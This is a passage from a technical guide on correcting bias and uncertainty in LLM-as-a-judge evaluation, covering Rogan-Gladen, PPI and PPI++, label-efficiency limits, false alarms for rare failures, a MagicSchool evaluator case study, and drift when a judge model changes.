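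To correct the bias, a team needs a calibration set of responses that people have also scored. The team can use this set in two main ways.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

Solving the equation above for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For this judge, the formula gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.9, which is the true pass rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

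A company does not know its judge's exact sensitivity and specificity. It has to estimate them from the calibration set, and any errors in these estimates carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of responses that only the judge has scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad responses in the calibration set. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. More judge scores shrink only the first term, while the other two depend on the human labels. The division then magnifies whatever uncertainty is left. With a J of 0.6, it makes the margin 1.67 times as wide.

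Suppose the company has 200 human labels and unlimited judge scores. A random sample from this product contains about 180 good responses and 20 bad ones, which gives a margin of ±7.4 points. A balanced set of 100 good and 100 bad would give a wider margin, ±8.9, because most of the product's responses are good and the estimate therefore depends mainly on sensitivity. Lee and colleagues propose a rule for dividing the labels, which here gives about 150 good and 50 bad. The margin is then narrower than with the balanced set, but not narrower than with the random sample. A team that still wants extra bad responses should not look for them among those the judge failed, because the judge's specificity would then seem too high.

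### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the two error rates. The judge's average differs from the true pass rate by the judge's average error, and the calibration set provides an estimate of that error:

corrected pass rate = judge's average on all traffic − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the labelled responses

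A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the example, people pass 180 of the 200 labelled responses. The judge passes 162 of those and 6 of the 20 that people fail, for a total of 168. Its average error is therefore (168 − 180)/200, or −6 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the judge's 84% pass rate gives 90%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided that the labelled responses are a random sample of the traffic being measured.

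With unlimited judge scores, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the judge's errors divided by the number of labels. This judge wrongly fails 9% of all responses and wrongly passes 3%, so the variance of its errors is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.116. The variance of the human verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so for this product the judge's average error is harder to estimate than the pass rate.

PPI extends easily to graded scores, because the judge's average error is defined for any numerical scale. Rogan-Gladen requires an error rate for every combination of correct grade and wrong grade the judge could give, which means 30 rates for six grades. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 200 labels, the judge gave the fourth of six grades to 312 of 1,000 items when only 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced this to about 265.

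### When correction beats counting the human labels

A team with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of labeled responses that people passed. The table compares the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, assuming a true pass rate of 90%, human labels on 200 randomly chosen responses, and unlimited judge scores.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
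|---|---|---|
| People alone | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.4 | ±3.4 |
| PPI | ±4.7 | ±3.0 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±3.6 | ±2.6 |

Rogan-Gladen and PPI both do better than using human labels alone when the judge is the better one, but worse when it is the weaker one, even with unlimited judge scores.

The better the product, the more accurate the automatic judge must be for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. When there are many labels and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, a formula from Lee and colleagues gives the accuracy the judge must exceed.

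| True pass rate | Sensitivity and specificity needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 80% | 89.0% |
| 90% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 95.8% |
| 99% | 99.0% |

Real judges are often too inaccurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, and none was accurate enough, including Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The Arena votes reflect personal taste, which may be harder to predict than whether a support answer states the returns policy correctly.

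*PPI++* (2023) limits the loss from a poor judge by giving its scores a weight, λ:

corrected pass rate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all traffic − judge's average on the labelled responses)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Suppose people pass 88% of the labelled responses, and the judge passes 82% of them but 84% of all traffic. The labelled sample was probably a little worse than the traffic as a whole, so the method raises the 88% estimate. The size of the increase depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict people's. With unlimited judge scores, the best weight is the covariance of the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. That is 0.40 for the weaker judge in the table and 0.67 for the better one. A weight of 0.40 would raise the estimate from 88% to 88.8%.

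Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass/fail verdicts and large samples, no method that relies only on these verdicts gives a narrower margin than PPI++ with the best weight. They also prove that Rogan-Gladen has a wider margin than ordinary PPI unless the judge is perfect.

They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and the researchers used a random 10% (41 to 49 votes) as human labels. For several combinations of judge and models, 90% intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true share of votes for Claude in 1,000 random splits. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. But these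 judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the team could have done without them. By the usual formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that, whatever the correction method, m human labels plus unlimited judge verdicts are worth at most m / (1 − ρ²) human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the team still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge.

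In this theorem, "no more accurate" means that the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the product's pass rate. A simple count shows why this matters. Suppose a product fails on 100 of 1,000 responses and the judge gives at least 100 wrong verdicts. If the judge catches 70 of the failures, it misses 30, so at least 70 of its errors must be good responses that it failed. The same holds for any other number of caught failures, so at least half the judge's flags are wrong. The squared correlation depends on this flag precision:

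ρ² = (flag precision − f)/(1 − f) × (share of failures caught − g)/(1 − g)

Here f is the share of responses that are bad and g is the share that the judge flags. If the flag precision is at most one half, the first factor is also at most one half, and the second factor is never more than 1. For the weaker judge in the example, the formula gives 0.375 × 0.643 = 0.24, so 200 labels are worth about 264.

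The theorem assumes pass/fail verdicts, randomly chosen labels, an unbiased estimate and a judge that agrees with people at least half the time. It also assumes the correction does not use the content of each request to predict where the judge will err. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI++ when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts.

A stronger judge raises the limit. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the product, where ε is less than 1, each label can count for up to 2/ε labels. The better judge in the example is wrong on 5% of responses and the product on 10%, so the limit is 4. The actual value is about 2.5, so 200 labels are worth about 507. Better judges may not overcome the limit, because products improve too. If a product passes 98% of the time, its judge has to agree with people on more than 98% of responses before a label can count for more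 than two.

In tests on MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The tests used models from 2024 and earlier, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the product.

High agreement with people does not guarantee any gain. Suppose a judge fails a random 10% of responses from a product with a 90% pass rate. It agrees with people 82% of the time and reports the right pass rate, but its verdicts contain no information about which responses are bad, so a team that used it would need as many human labels as before.

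The value of needing fewer labels depends on how long each one takes. Measuring a 90% pass rate to within ±2 points takes about 864 labels with people alone. With the best weight, the weaker judge reduces this to about 656 and the better one to about 341. The weaker judge therefore saves three and a half hours if each label takes a minute, or 69 hours if each takes 20 minutes, as labels for some medical or coding answers might.

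A team can save more human labelling where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge that can read the payment record may be almost always right about whether a refund went through. Dividing the responses into groups and correcting the scores for each group separately helps less. Dorner and colleagues found that in comparisons of top models, this rarely gained more than a factor of two over using only human labels from the same groups.

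### When the labels come from older traffic

Human labels take time to collect, so a team may want to apply last month's calibration set to this month's traffic. Researchers disagree about which correction to use then. Chen, Lu and colleagues prefer PPI++ because its margins of error are narrower, but they assume the labelled responses are a random sample of the traffic being measured. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the pass rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

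Suppose the team labelled its sample when the pass rate was 90%, and the rate has since fallen to 80%. The table shows the result each method would give with the weaker judge, ignoring sampling error. In the last column, the new bad responses are also harder to recognise, and the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5.

| Method | Only the pass rate changed | Specificity also fell |
|---|---|---|
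| True pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Raw judge scores | 78% | 82% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 80% | 86.7% |
| PPI | 84% | 88% |
| PPI++ with the old weight | 87.6% | 89.2% |

PPI++ does worst because it relies most heavily on the old human average. Rogan-Gladen is exactly right in the first case, but in the second it overstates the pass rate by almost 7 points and is less accurate than the raw scores. Judges make more mistakes on long answers and on some kinds of request, so a team can't assume that error rates stay constant when the mix of traffic changes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends its own estimate, which is based on the judge's error rates, to cases where those rates differ between groups.

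Fresh labels solve the problem for every method. If the team labels some randomly chosen responses each week, it can use PPI++ and has less need for Rogan-Gladen's robustness. Rogan-Gladen is more useful for a quick estimate between rounds of labelling, when the team has reason to think only the pass rate has changed. The judge may also have changed since people labelled the sample, which would invalidate all of these corrections.

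### Comparing two versions of a product

A company often cares less about the exact pass rate than about whether a new version is better than the old one. If the judge had the same error rates for both versions, raw scores would understate the difference but still show which version is better. But the error rates may differ, because the new version may write in a style that the judge overrates.

Suppose both versions have a pass rate of 90%, but the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for the old version and 0.93 for the new one, with a specificity of 0.7 for both. The raw scores are 84% and 86.7%, a false gain of 2.7 points. If the company applies the old version's Rogan-Gladen correction to both, it gets 90% and 94.5%. The correction increases the false gain to 4.5 points because it divides every difference by 0.6, whether or not the difference is real.

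*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw scores | Shared Rogan-Gladen correction | Separate PPI++ corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
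| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the raw scores put it far behind and the shared correction widened the gap. The 95% intervals for both methods excluded zero, so a team would have confidently chosen the wrong model. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided this error, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

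The team could have spotted the problem by comparing J for the two models. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each version, along with the difference and its confidence interval. This check can miss smaller problems, though. In maths, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still produced a lead for Qwen that looked real.

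The safest approach is to label a random sample from each version and correct each version's score separately with PPI++. This doubles the number of labels. With 200 labels per version, the weaker judge from the example and pass rates near 90%, the margin for the difference is still about ±5 points, so the team could not reliably detect a 4-point gain. The margin is usually narrower if the team replays the same requests through both versions and labels both answers to each chosen request, because requests that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. Separate samples and corrections are also safest when comparing languages or groups of users, since a judge may make more errors in Burmese than in English.

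Raw judge scores can mislead comparisons even when they agree well with people's scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) averaged the scores of a panel of six judge models on 860 essays by English learners about four topics. The panel agreed well with trained raters on 30 randomly chosen essays per topic (weighted kappa = 0.66). Its scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel had scored essays on one topic too high and essays on another slightly too low. After correction by prediction-powered inference (PPI), using the raters' scores for the same 120 essays, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

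In Arawjo's simulations of graded scores, the risk of a false finding was highest, for several measures of agreement, when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group looks statistically significant. With pass/fail verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test.

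### How few labels are too few

*PPI++* describes its weighting as "essentially never worse" than either human labels alone or ordinary PPI, which holds when there are enough labels to estimate the weight well. In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) found that with very few labels, PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone. They compare the problem to fitting a regression line through a handful of points, where a few unusual ones can tilt the line. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also questions the claim, because the method depends heavily on the small labelled sample even with infinitely many judge scores.

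Arawjo's software package, evalstats, therefore does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per version or group, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30. The package also sets the weight more conservatively when there are few labels, which can reduce precision somewhat if the judge is very good.

These minimums keep the method from breaking down but don't make the estimate precise. With 30 labels and a 90% pass rate, human labels alone give a margin of error of about ±11 points. At the same pass rate, a sample of 15 has a 21% chance of containing no bad responses, in which case it provides no evidence about how the judge handles them. At a 99% pass rate, even a sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none.

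Perfect agreement in a small sample can also be misleading. If the judge and the reviewers agree on all 30 labelled responses, PPI treats the judge as error-free and adds no uncertainty, although a judge that errs on 5% of responses would still agree on all 30 about a fifth of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary responses to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

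Before collecting labels, a team can estimate what the judge will add. If N responses have judge scores and m of them also have human labels, the labels are worth about

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

With 30 labels, 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, this comes to 47 labels, 17 more than people provided. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which for pass/fail verdicts corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. The weaker judge in the worked example has a ρ² of 0.24, just above that minimum.

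The labels must also be separate from those the team used to improve the judge. If engineers adjust the prompt until the judge matches the human labels on 200 responses, it will err less often on those 200 than on live traffic, and the correction will be too small. LinkedIn, for example, could not use the precedents it revised while building its judge and would need a new random sample.

### When the reviewers disagree

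All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth, so reviewers' errors remain in the corrected score. If reviewers disagree because the rubric is vague, the team should fix the rubric and label the sample again.

Some disagreement will remain because people want different things, so the team has to decide what the pass rate means before anyone starts labelling. Suppose three reviewers score 100 responses. All three pass 70 of them, two out of three pass another 20, and nobody passes the last 10. The pass rate is 90% by majority vote, 83.3% when averaged across reviewers, and 70% if all three must pass a response. Any of these is a reasonable target for correcting the judge's scores, provided that the team uses the same rule for every label.

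The choice also affects how to assign reviewers. To estimate the average reviewer's pass rate, a team usually learns more from 600 responses with one randomly assigned reviewer each than from 200 responses with three reviewers each. A majority vote needs several reviewers for each response. Either way, at least some responses need a second reviewer, or the team won't know how much its reviewers disagree.

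Arawjo points out that PPI does not require reviewers to agree. However, it does not resolve their disagreements. Lee and colleagues suggest that where people consistently differ, the quantity to estimate may be the distribution of their verdicts. The shoe shop, for example, could report that 70% of answers satisfy all reviewers, 20% divide them and 10% satisfy none. If the answers that divide reviewers are mostly long, the shop might let customers choose between short and detailed replies.

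## Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Statistical correction can give a company the right pass rate, but it doesn't show which responses are bad. To fix a rare failure, an engineer has to read real cases of it, and most of the responses an evaluator flags may be fine.

Suppose 100 of the million responses produced in a day contain a dangerous error. An evaluator catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good responses. It raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so its flag precision, the share of flagged responses that are real failures, is 0.9%. Reviewing every flag at five minutes each would take 841 hours. The evaluator judges 99% of all responses correctly, but most of its flags are false because good responses outnumber bad ones 9,999 to 1.

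Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a paper on predicting violence by defendants awaiting trial, gives the general rule. If a share f of cases is bad, a flag precision of at least q requires

share of failures caught / false-alarm rate ≥ q/(1 − q) × (1 − f)/f

If one response in 10,000 is bad, this ratio must be at least 9,999 for at least half the flags to be real. The evaluator above has a ratio of 95. The table assumes an evaluator that catches 95% of failures.

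| How common the failure is | Flag precision at a 1% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate at which half the flags are real | False-alarm rate at which 90% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.96% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.095% | 0.011% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.0095% | 0.0011% |

Even catching all 100 failures would raise the evaluator's precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Rescaling the judge's scores to match real probabilities doesn't help either. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the ratio unchanged at the corresponding cut-off. A stricter cut-off can raise the ratio, but the evaluator then misses more failures.

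Some problems that companies look for are this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. These figures are for users' messages, not bad responses, but detection poses the same problem. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

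The number of flags is also a poor measure of the number of failures. If the false-alarm rate in the example rose from 1% to 1.1%, the evaluator would raise about 1,000 more flags a day, ten times the number of real failures, even though the product had not changed.

### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

MagicSchool's AI tools for schools handle millions of messages a month. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms from the company's automatic evaluators came to outnumber real ones. Each of the 21 evaluators looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, praising poor work or stopping mid-sentence. Analysts review the flagged responses and decide whether the product needs to change. The evaluators do not block anything, and a separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

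Over six months, the evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model judge re-examined all of these failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The second judge can be wrong too, so this figure measures how often the judges disagreed and is only a rough guide to the share of false alarms. MagicSchool then made three changes.

Most evaluators now run the same judge three to five times and flag a response only if every run fails it. They stop as soon as one run passes the response, so a good response usually needs about one call. A response that fails the first run but passes a later one goes on a lower-priority list. A bad response that passes the first run appears on neither list.

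For each evaluator, the team chose the judge model and the number of runs together. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 12 evaluators, mostly those for tone, writing and teaching; GPT-5.4 for eight, including the checks on maths and structure; and Claude Haiku 4.5 for one.

**Stricter definitions of failure.** Ten rubrics now require an unambiguous failure, and six require the failure to dominate the response. In eleven, the judge now decides whether the response as a whole shows the failure. Previously, any item on a checklist could trigger a flag, which produces many false alarms when the checklist is long. If a judge wrongly marks each of ten items on 0.5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly fail almost 5% of them.

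Under the old rubric for flattery, a response failed if it had three phrases of strong praise close together, so teachers' assistants failed when they praised a paragraph and then explained how to improve it. Under the new rubric, a response fails only if it has at least five such phrases, they visibly crowd out the teaching, and the problem is obvious on a careful first reading.

The team needed to check that the evaluators hadn't stopped flagging anything, so it used two test sets. The first contained 2,482 difficult requests, written with the help of language models, along with Sonnet 4.5's ordinary responses. The team used it to measure how often each evaluator raised a flag. The second contained 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The team produced most of these by prompting models to fail, but wrote many of the safety cases by hand because commercial models refused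 to produce them. People reviewed every case and dropped the borderline ones. In one severe case, a student wrote that everything was falling apart, and the chatbot answered only the schoolwork question. The team rejected a draft rubric that passed this response.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 difficult cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among those flags | 24 | 43 |
| Flag precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
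| Severe cases caught by the weakest evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

The evaluator for shallow answers flagged 54.7% of the difficult cases before the changes and 0.12% afterwards. The number of real failures found probably rose because the team also tightened nine rubrics to target the failures it cared about most. Rohlfs and colleagues did not test every combination of changes, but their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. Five evaluators use a single run, so repeated runs cannot explain their gains. One of the five, which checks whether the language is too advanced for the students, went from flagging 11.3% of cases to flagging none.

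### How much of the gain would carry over

The share of flags that were correct, 48.9%, depends heavily on failures that are easy to recognise. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were truncated or malformed responses, and the two evaluators that check for these raised no false flags. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which only 13 (22%) were correct.

Precision would probably be lower on live traffic. The 45 remaining false flags came from 52,122 verdicts (21 evaluators on 2,482 cases), an average false-alarm rate of 0.086%. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 responses and an evaluator with that false-alarm rate catches it 95% of the time, only about 10% of the evaluator's flags would be correct. The test requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic may cause fewer false alarms, but the study did not measure this.

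The test set is also too small to show that an evaluator is good enough for such rare failures. Eight evaluators raised no flags on its 2,482 cases, but their false-alarm rates could still be as high as 0.12% (at 95% confidence). Showing that a rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 good responses with no false flags.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They adjusted the evaluators on the same difficult cases they used to report the result, so new cases might produce more flags. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but many of the earlier 4,002 were decided by fixed rules, so the comparison between the two sets is not exact.

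Both test sets are artificial. MagicSchool had once used real conversations, but they contained too few failures to measure anything. But constructed cases can misrepresent how an evaluator behaves in use. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on medical notes with deliberate errors, and then on notes from commercial products. None of the thresholds set on the constructed notes carried over to the commercial ones.

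The perfect score on severe failures is weaker evidence than it looks. The team kept a case only if several model judges also recognised the failure, which excluded severe failures that models tend to overlook. The samples were also small, so an evaluator that caught all 12 of its cases could have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

The study also doesn't measure moderate failures. A rubric that requires a failure to dominate the response will pass a long, useful lesson with one bad paragraph. MagicSchool may be right to ignore such cases, but ignoring them means that some of the fall in flags comes from a narrower definition of failure. Checking the remaining flags cannot show how many moderate failures the evaluators now miss.

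Five more evaluators, which checked whether a response followed all its instructions, never became usable. Even their best versions flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the difficult cases. The instructions are long and differ between conversations, so a fixed rubric cannot list what to check. Rohlfs and colleagues now think it is better to choose the few instructions that matter most and build an evaluator for each.

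### Why asking the same judge again helps so little

If three runs of a judge made errors independently, requiring all three to flag a response would cut a false-alarm rate of 1% to one in a million. But in an early test with three of MagicSchool's evaluators, going from one run to three with the same rubric reduced flags by only about 40%.

Each run is a separate call, but every run reads the same response and rubric. If the rubric's wording makes useful praise look like flattery, all the runs are likely to make the same mistake.

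Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated runs. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

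Suppose a judge has a false-alarm rate p and its errors have a correlation ρ between runs. If one run wrongly flags a response, the chance that another run will too is ρ + (1 − ρ)p. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.7, that is 70.3%, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. The table shows how many of a million good responses would be wrongly flagged under a rule that flags a response only if every run fails it, calculated with the statistical model that Yang and colleagues used for votes.

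| Correlation between errors | One run | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10,000 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | almost none |
| 0.7 | 10,000 | about 5,800 | about 4,600 |
| 0.95 | 10,000 | about 9,300 | about 9,000 |

The correlations come from a different task, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, the 42% drop with three runs at a correlation of 0.7 is close to what MagicSchool saw. Different models on a panel also share errors, though often fewer. Correcting the rubric can remove errors that recur in every run, which may be why it helped MagicSchool more than repeated runs did. A second check that uses other evidence, such as the payment record for a refund, is also less likely to repeat the first judge's mistake.

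Counting a failure only when the judge fails the response in all five runs misses many failures that are real but not obvious. If a judge recognises a particular failure in 80% of its runs, it will fail that response five times in a row only 33% of the time.

### A review queue and a filter need different settings

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged response. The table compares two evaluators on a million responses, 100 of which are failures. The analysts have time to read 100 of the flagged responses, chosen at random.

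| | Sensitive evaluator | Strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 95 | 60 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| False flags | 9,999 | 100 |
| Real failures the analysts find | about 1 | about 38 |
| Failures that get through if it is used as a filter | 5 | 40 |

The strict evaluator is much better for a review queue. It misses more failures, but failures are also missed when nobody reads their flags. Analysts looking for the cause of a recurring problem do not need every case, and 38 examples are plenty. If most flags are false, analysts may also start to dismiss the real ones.

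A filter blocks every response the evaluator flags, so the analysts' time no longer matters. The sensitive evaluator would stop 35 more failures than the strict one, but it would also block 9,899 more good responses, or about 283 for each extra failure. That may be worthwhile if the failure is recommending a lethal dose of a medicine, but hardly if it is a rude answer. Rohlfs and colleagues say their unanimous rule would be wrong for a filter on live conversations, because a single lenient run can let a harmful response through.

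A flag can also lead to something milder than a block. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, so a person whose message triggers a false alarm still gets an answer.

### Dividing the work between models and people

Call centres face a similar problem when software checks whether their staff followed the rules. A false report that an employee failed to greet a customer can lead to needless coaching and make staff distrust the system. *STREAQ* (Sood, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested a cascade for this work. A small model answers first, and a trained classifier sends the answers that look doubtful to a larger model. People check flagged calls only after these steps.

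The table shows results for the less common answer to each question, such as "no" when nearly all employees greet the customer. The costs are projections for 1.5 million conversations a day.

| Method | Precision | Share caught | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 54.2% | 64.1% | $3,070 |
| Larger model on everything | 79.0% | 77.3% | $34,162 |
| Doubtful answers to the larger model, with the small model's reasoning | 70.2% | 61.2% | $17,842 |
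| The same, without that reasoning | 76.2% | 71.9% | $17,842 |

The larger model did better without the small model's reasoning, which sometimes misled it. The researchers selected the calls so that both answers were reasonably common. Some of these failures are much rarer in a real call centre, so precision there would be lower for every method.

Meta's system for agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses gives people a larger role. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe its tiers:

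1. The judge and a reviewer label each sampled conversation independently.
2. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides.
3. The best annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

For one agent, the judge alone found 53.8% of the conversations in which the agent completed the customer's task, with a precision of 66.7%. Reviewers alone found 73.1%, with a precision of 51.3%. Together they found 76.9%, with a precision of 71.4%. The combination also did best for a second agent, but Luo and Gao give no margins of error. The figures imply that completed tasks were common, making up about a third of the first agent's conversations, so this was a far easier detection problem than MagicSchool's.

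Meta's reviewers label conversations whether or not the judge has found a fault, so the company can measure what its judge misses. MagicSchool's analysts mainly see flagged responses, so they would also have to read a random sample of unflagged ones to measure this.

Luo and Gao judge their system mainly by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). They prefer it to precision because it does not change just because failures become rarer. That is an advantage when correcting an average, but it can be badly misleading when running a queue. The evaluator at the start of this section has an excellent J of 0.94, yet more than 99% of its flags are false.

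### When an evaluator raises no alarms

An evaluator can also miss real failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic check that decides whether a conversation passes flagged nothing.

The judge had often detected such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about possible faults in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the contents of the cart or the confirmation of an order. But its rubric had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The automatic check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. A better judge would not have helped, because its scores could not add a conversation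 to the queue.

A company can detect this kind of fault by sending made-up severe failures through the whole system and checking that they reach an analyst. Some of these should be responses that leave out something important, because judges are worst at recognising these. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge on pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a single error. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50–63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not make the judges usable for detecting omissions.

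It helped to have a model list the facts from the consultation and then check the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

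## Telling a worse product from a changed judge

Rohlfs and colleagues report that the share of MagicSchool's responses that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a single day because a vendor had upgraded the judge model. The team had to spend time investigating before it could be sure that the product had not changed.

A fall that large at least looks suspicious. If the upgrade had lowered the pass rate from 97% to 94%, the team might have blamed its latest product change and undone it. If the new judge had been more lenient, it could have hidden a real decline in quality.

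### Three reasons why a score moves

A lasting change in scores, known as drift, can come from the product, the users' requests or the judge. The product changes when a company replaces the model, edits its instructions or moves it to other servers. The judge changes when a vendor updates the judge's model or the team edits the rubric.

A change in the mix of requests can lower a score even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot passes on 95% of questions about sizes and 70% of disputes about refunds. When disputes make up 10% of traffic, the overall pass rate is 92.5%. If disputes rise to 30% after Christmas, the rate falls to 87.5%, although the chatbot handles both kinds of request as well as before.

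To find the cause, a team can change one of the three and hold the others constant.

| Suspected cause | Check | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Rescore stored responses with today's judge | The same responses get different scores |
| Product | Replay stored requests through today's product, and score the old and new responses with the same judge | The new responses score lower |
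| Requests | Compare pass rates within each type of request | The rates hold steady while the mix changes |

For MagicSchool's incident, the first check would have been enough. The team could have rescored 100 responses from the day before the pass rate fell, for about a dollar at one cent per judgment. If only about 11 had passed instead of 97, the team would have known that the judge had changed.

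The last check works only if the types are narrow enough. If customers start asking harder questions about refunds, the pass rate for refunds will fall too. Replaying last month's refund questions helps, because the product should still answer those as well as it did then.

### What a new version of the judge changes

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score the same 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs, each with an older and a newer version of the same model. In every pair, the average score differed between versions by more than chance could explain.

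| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

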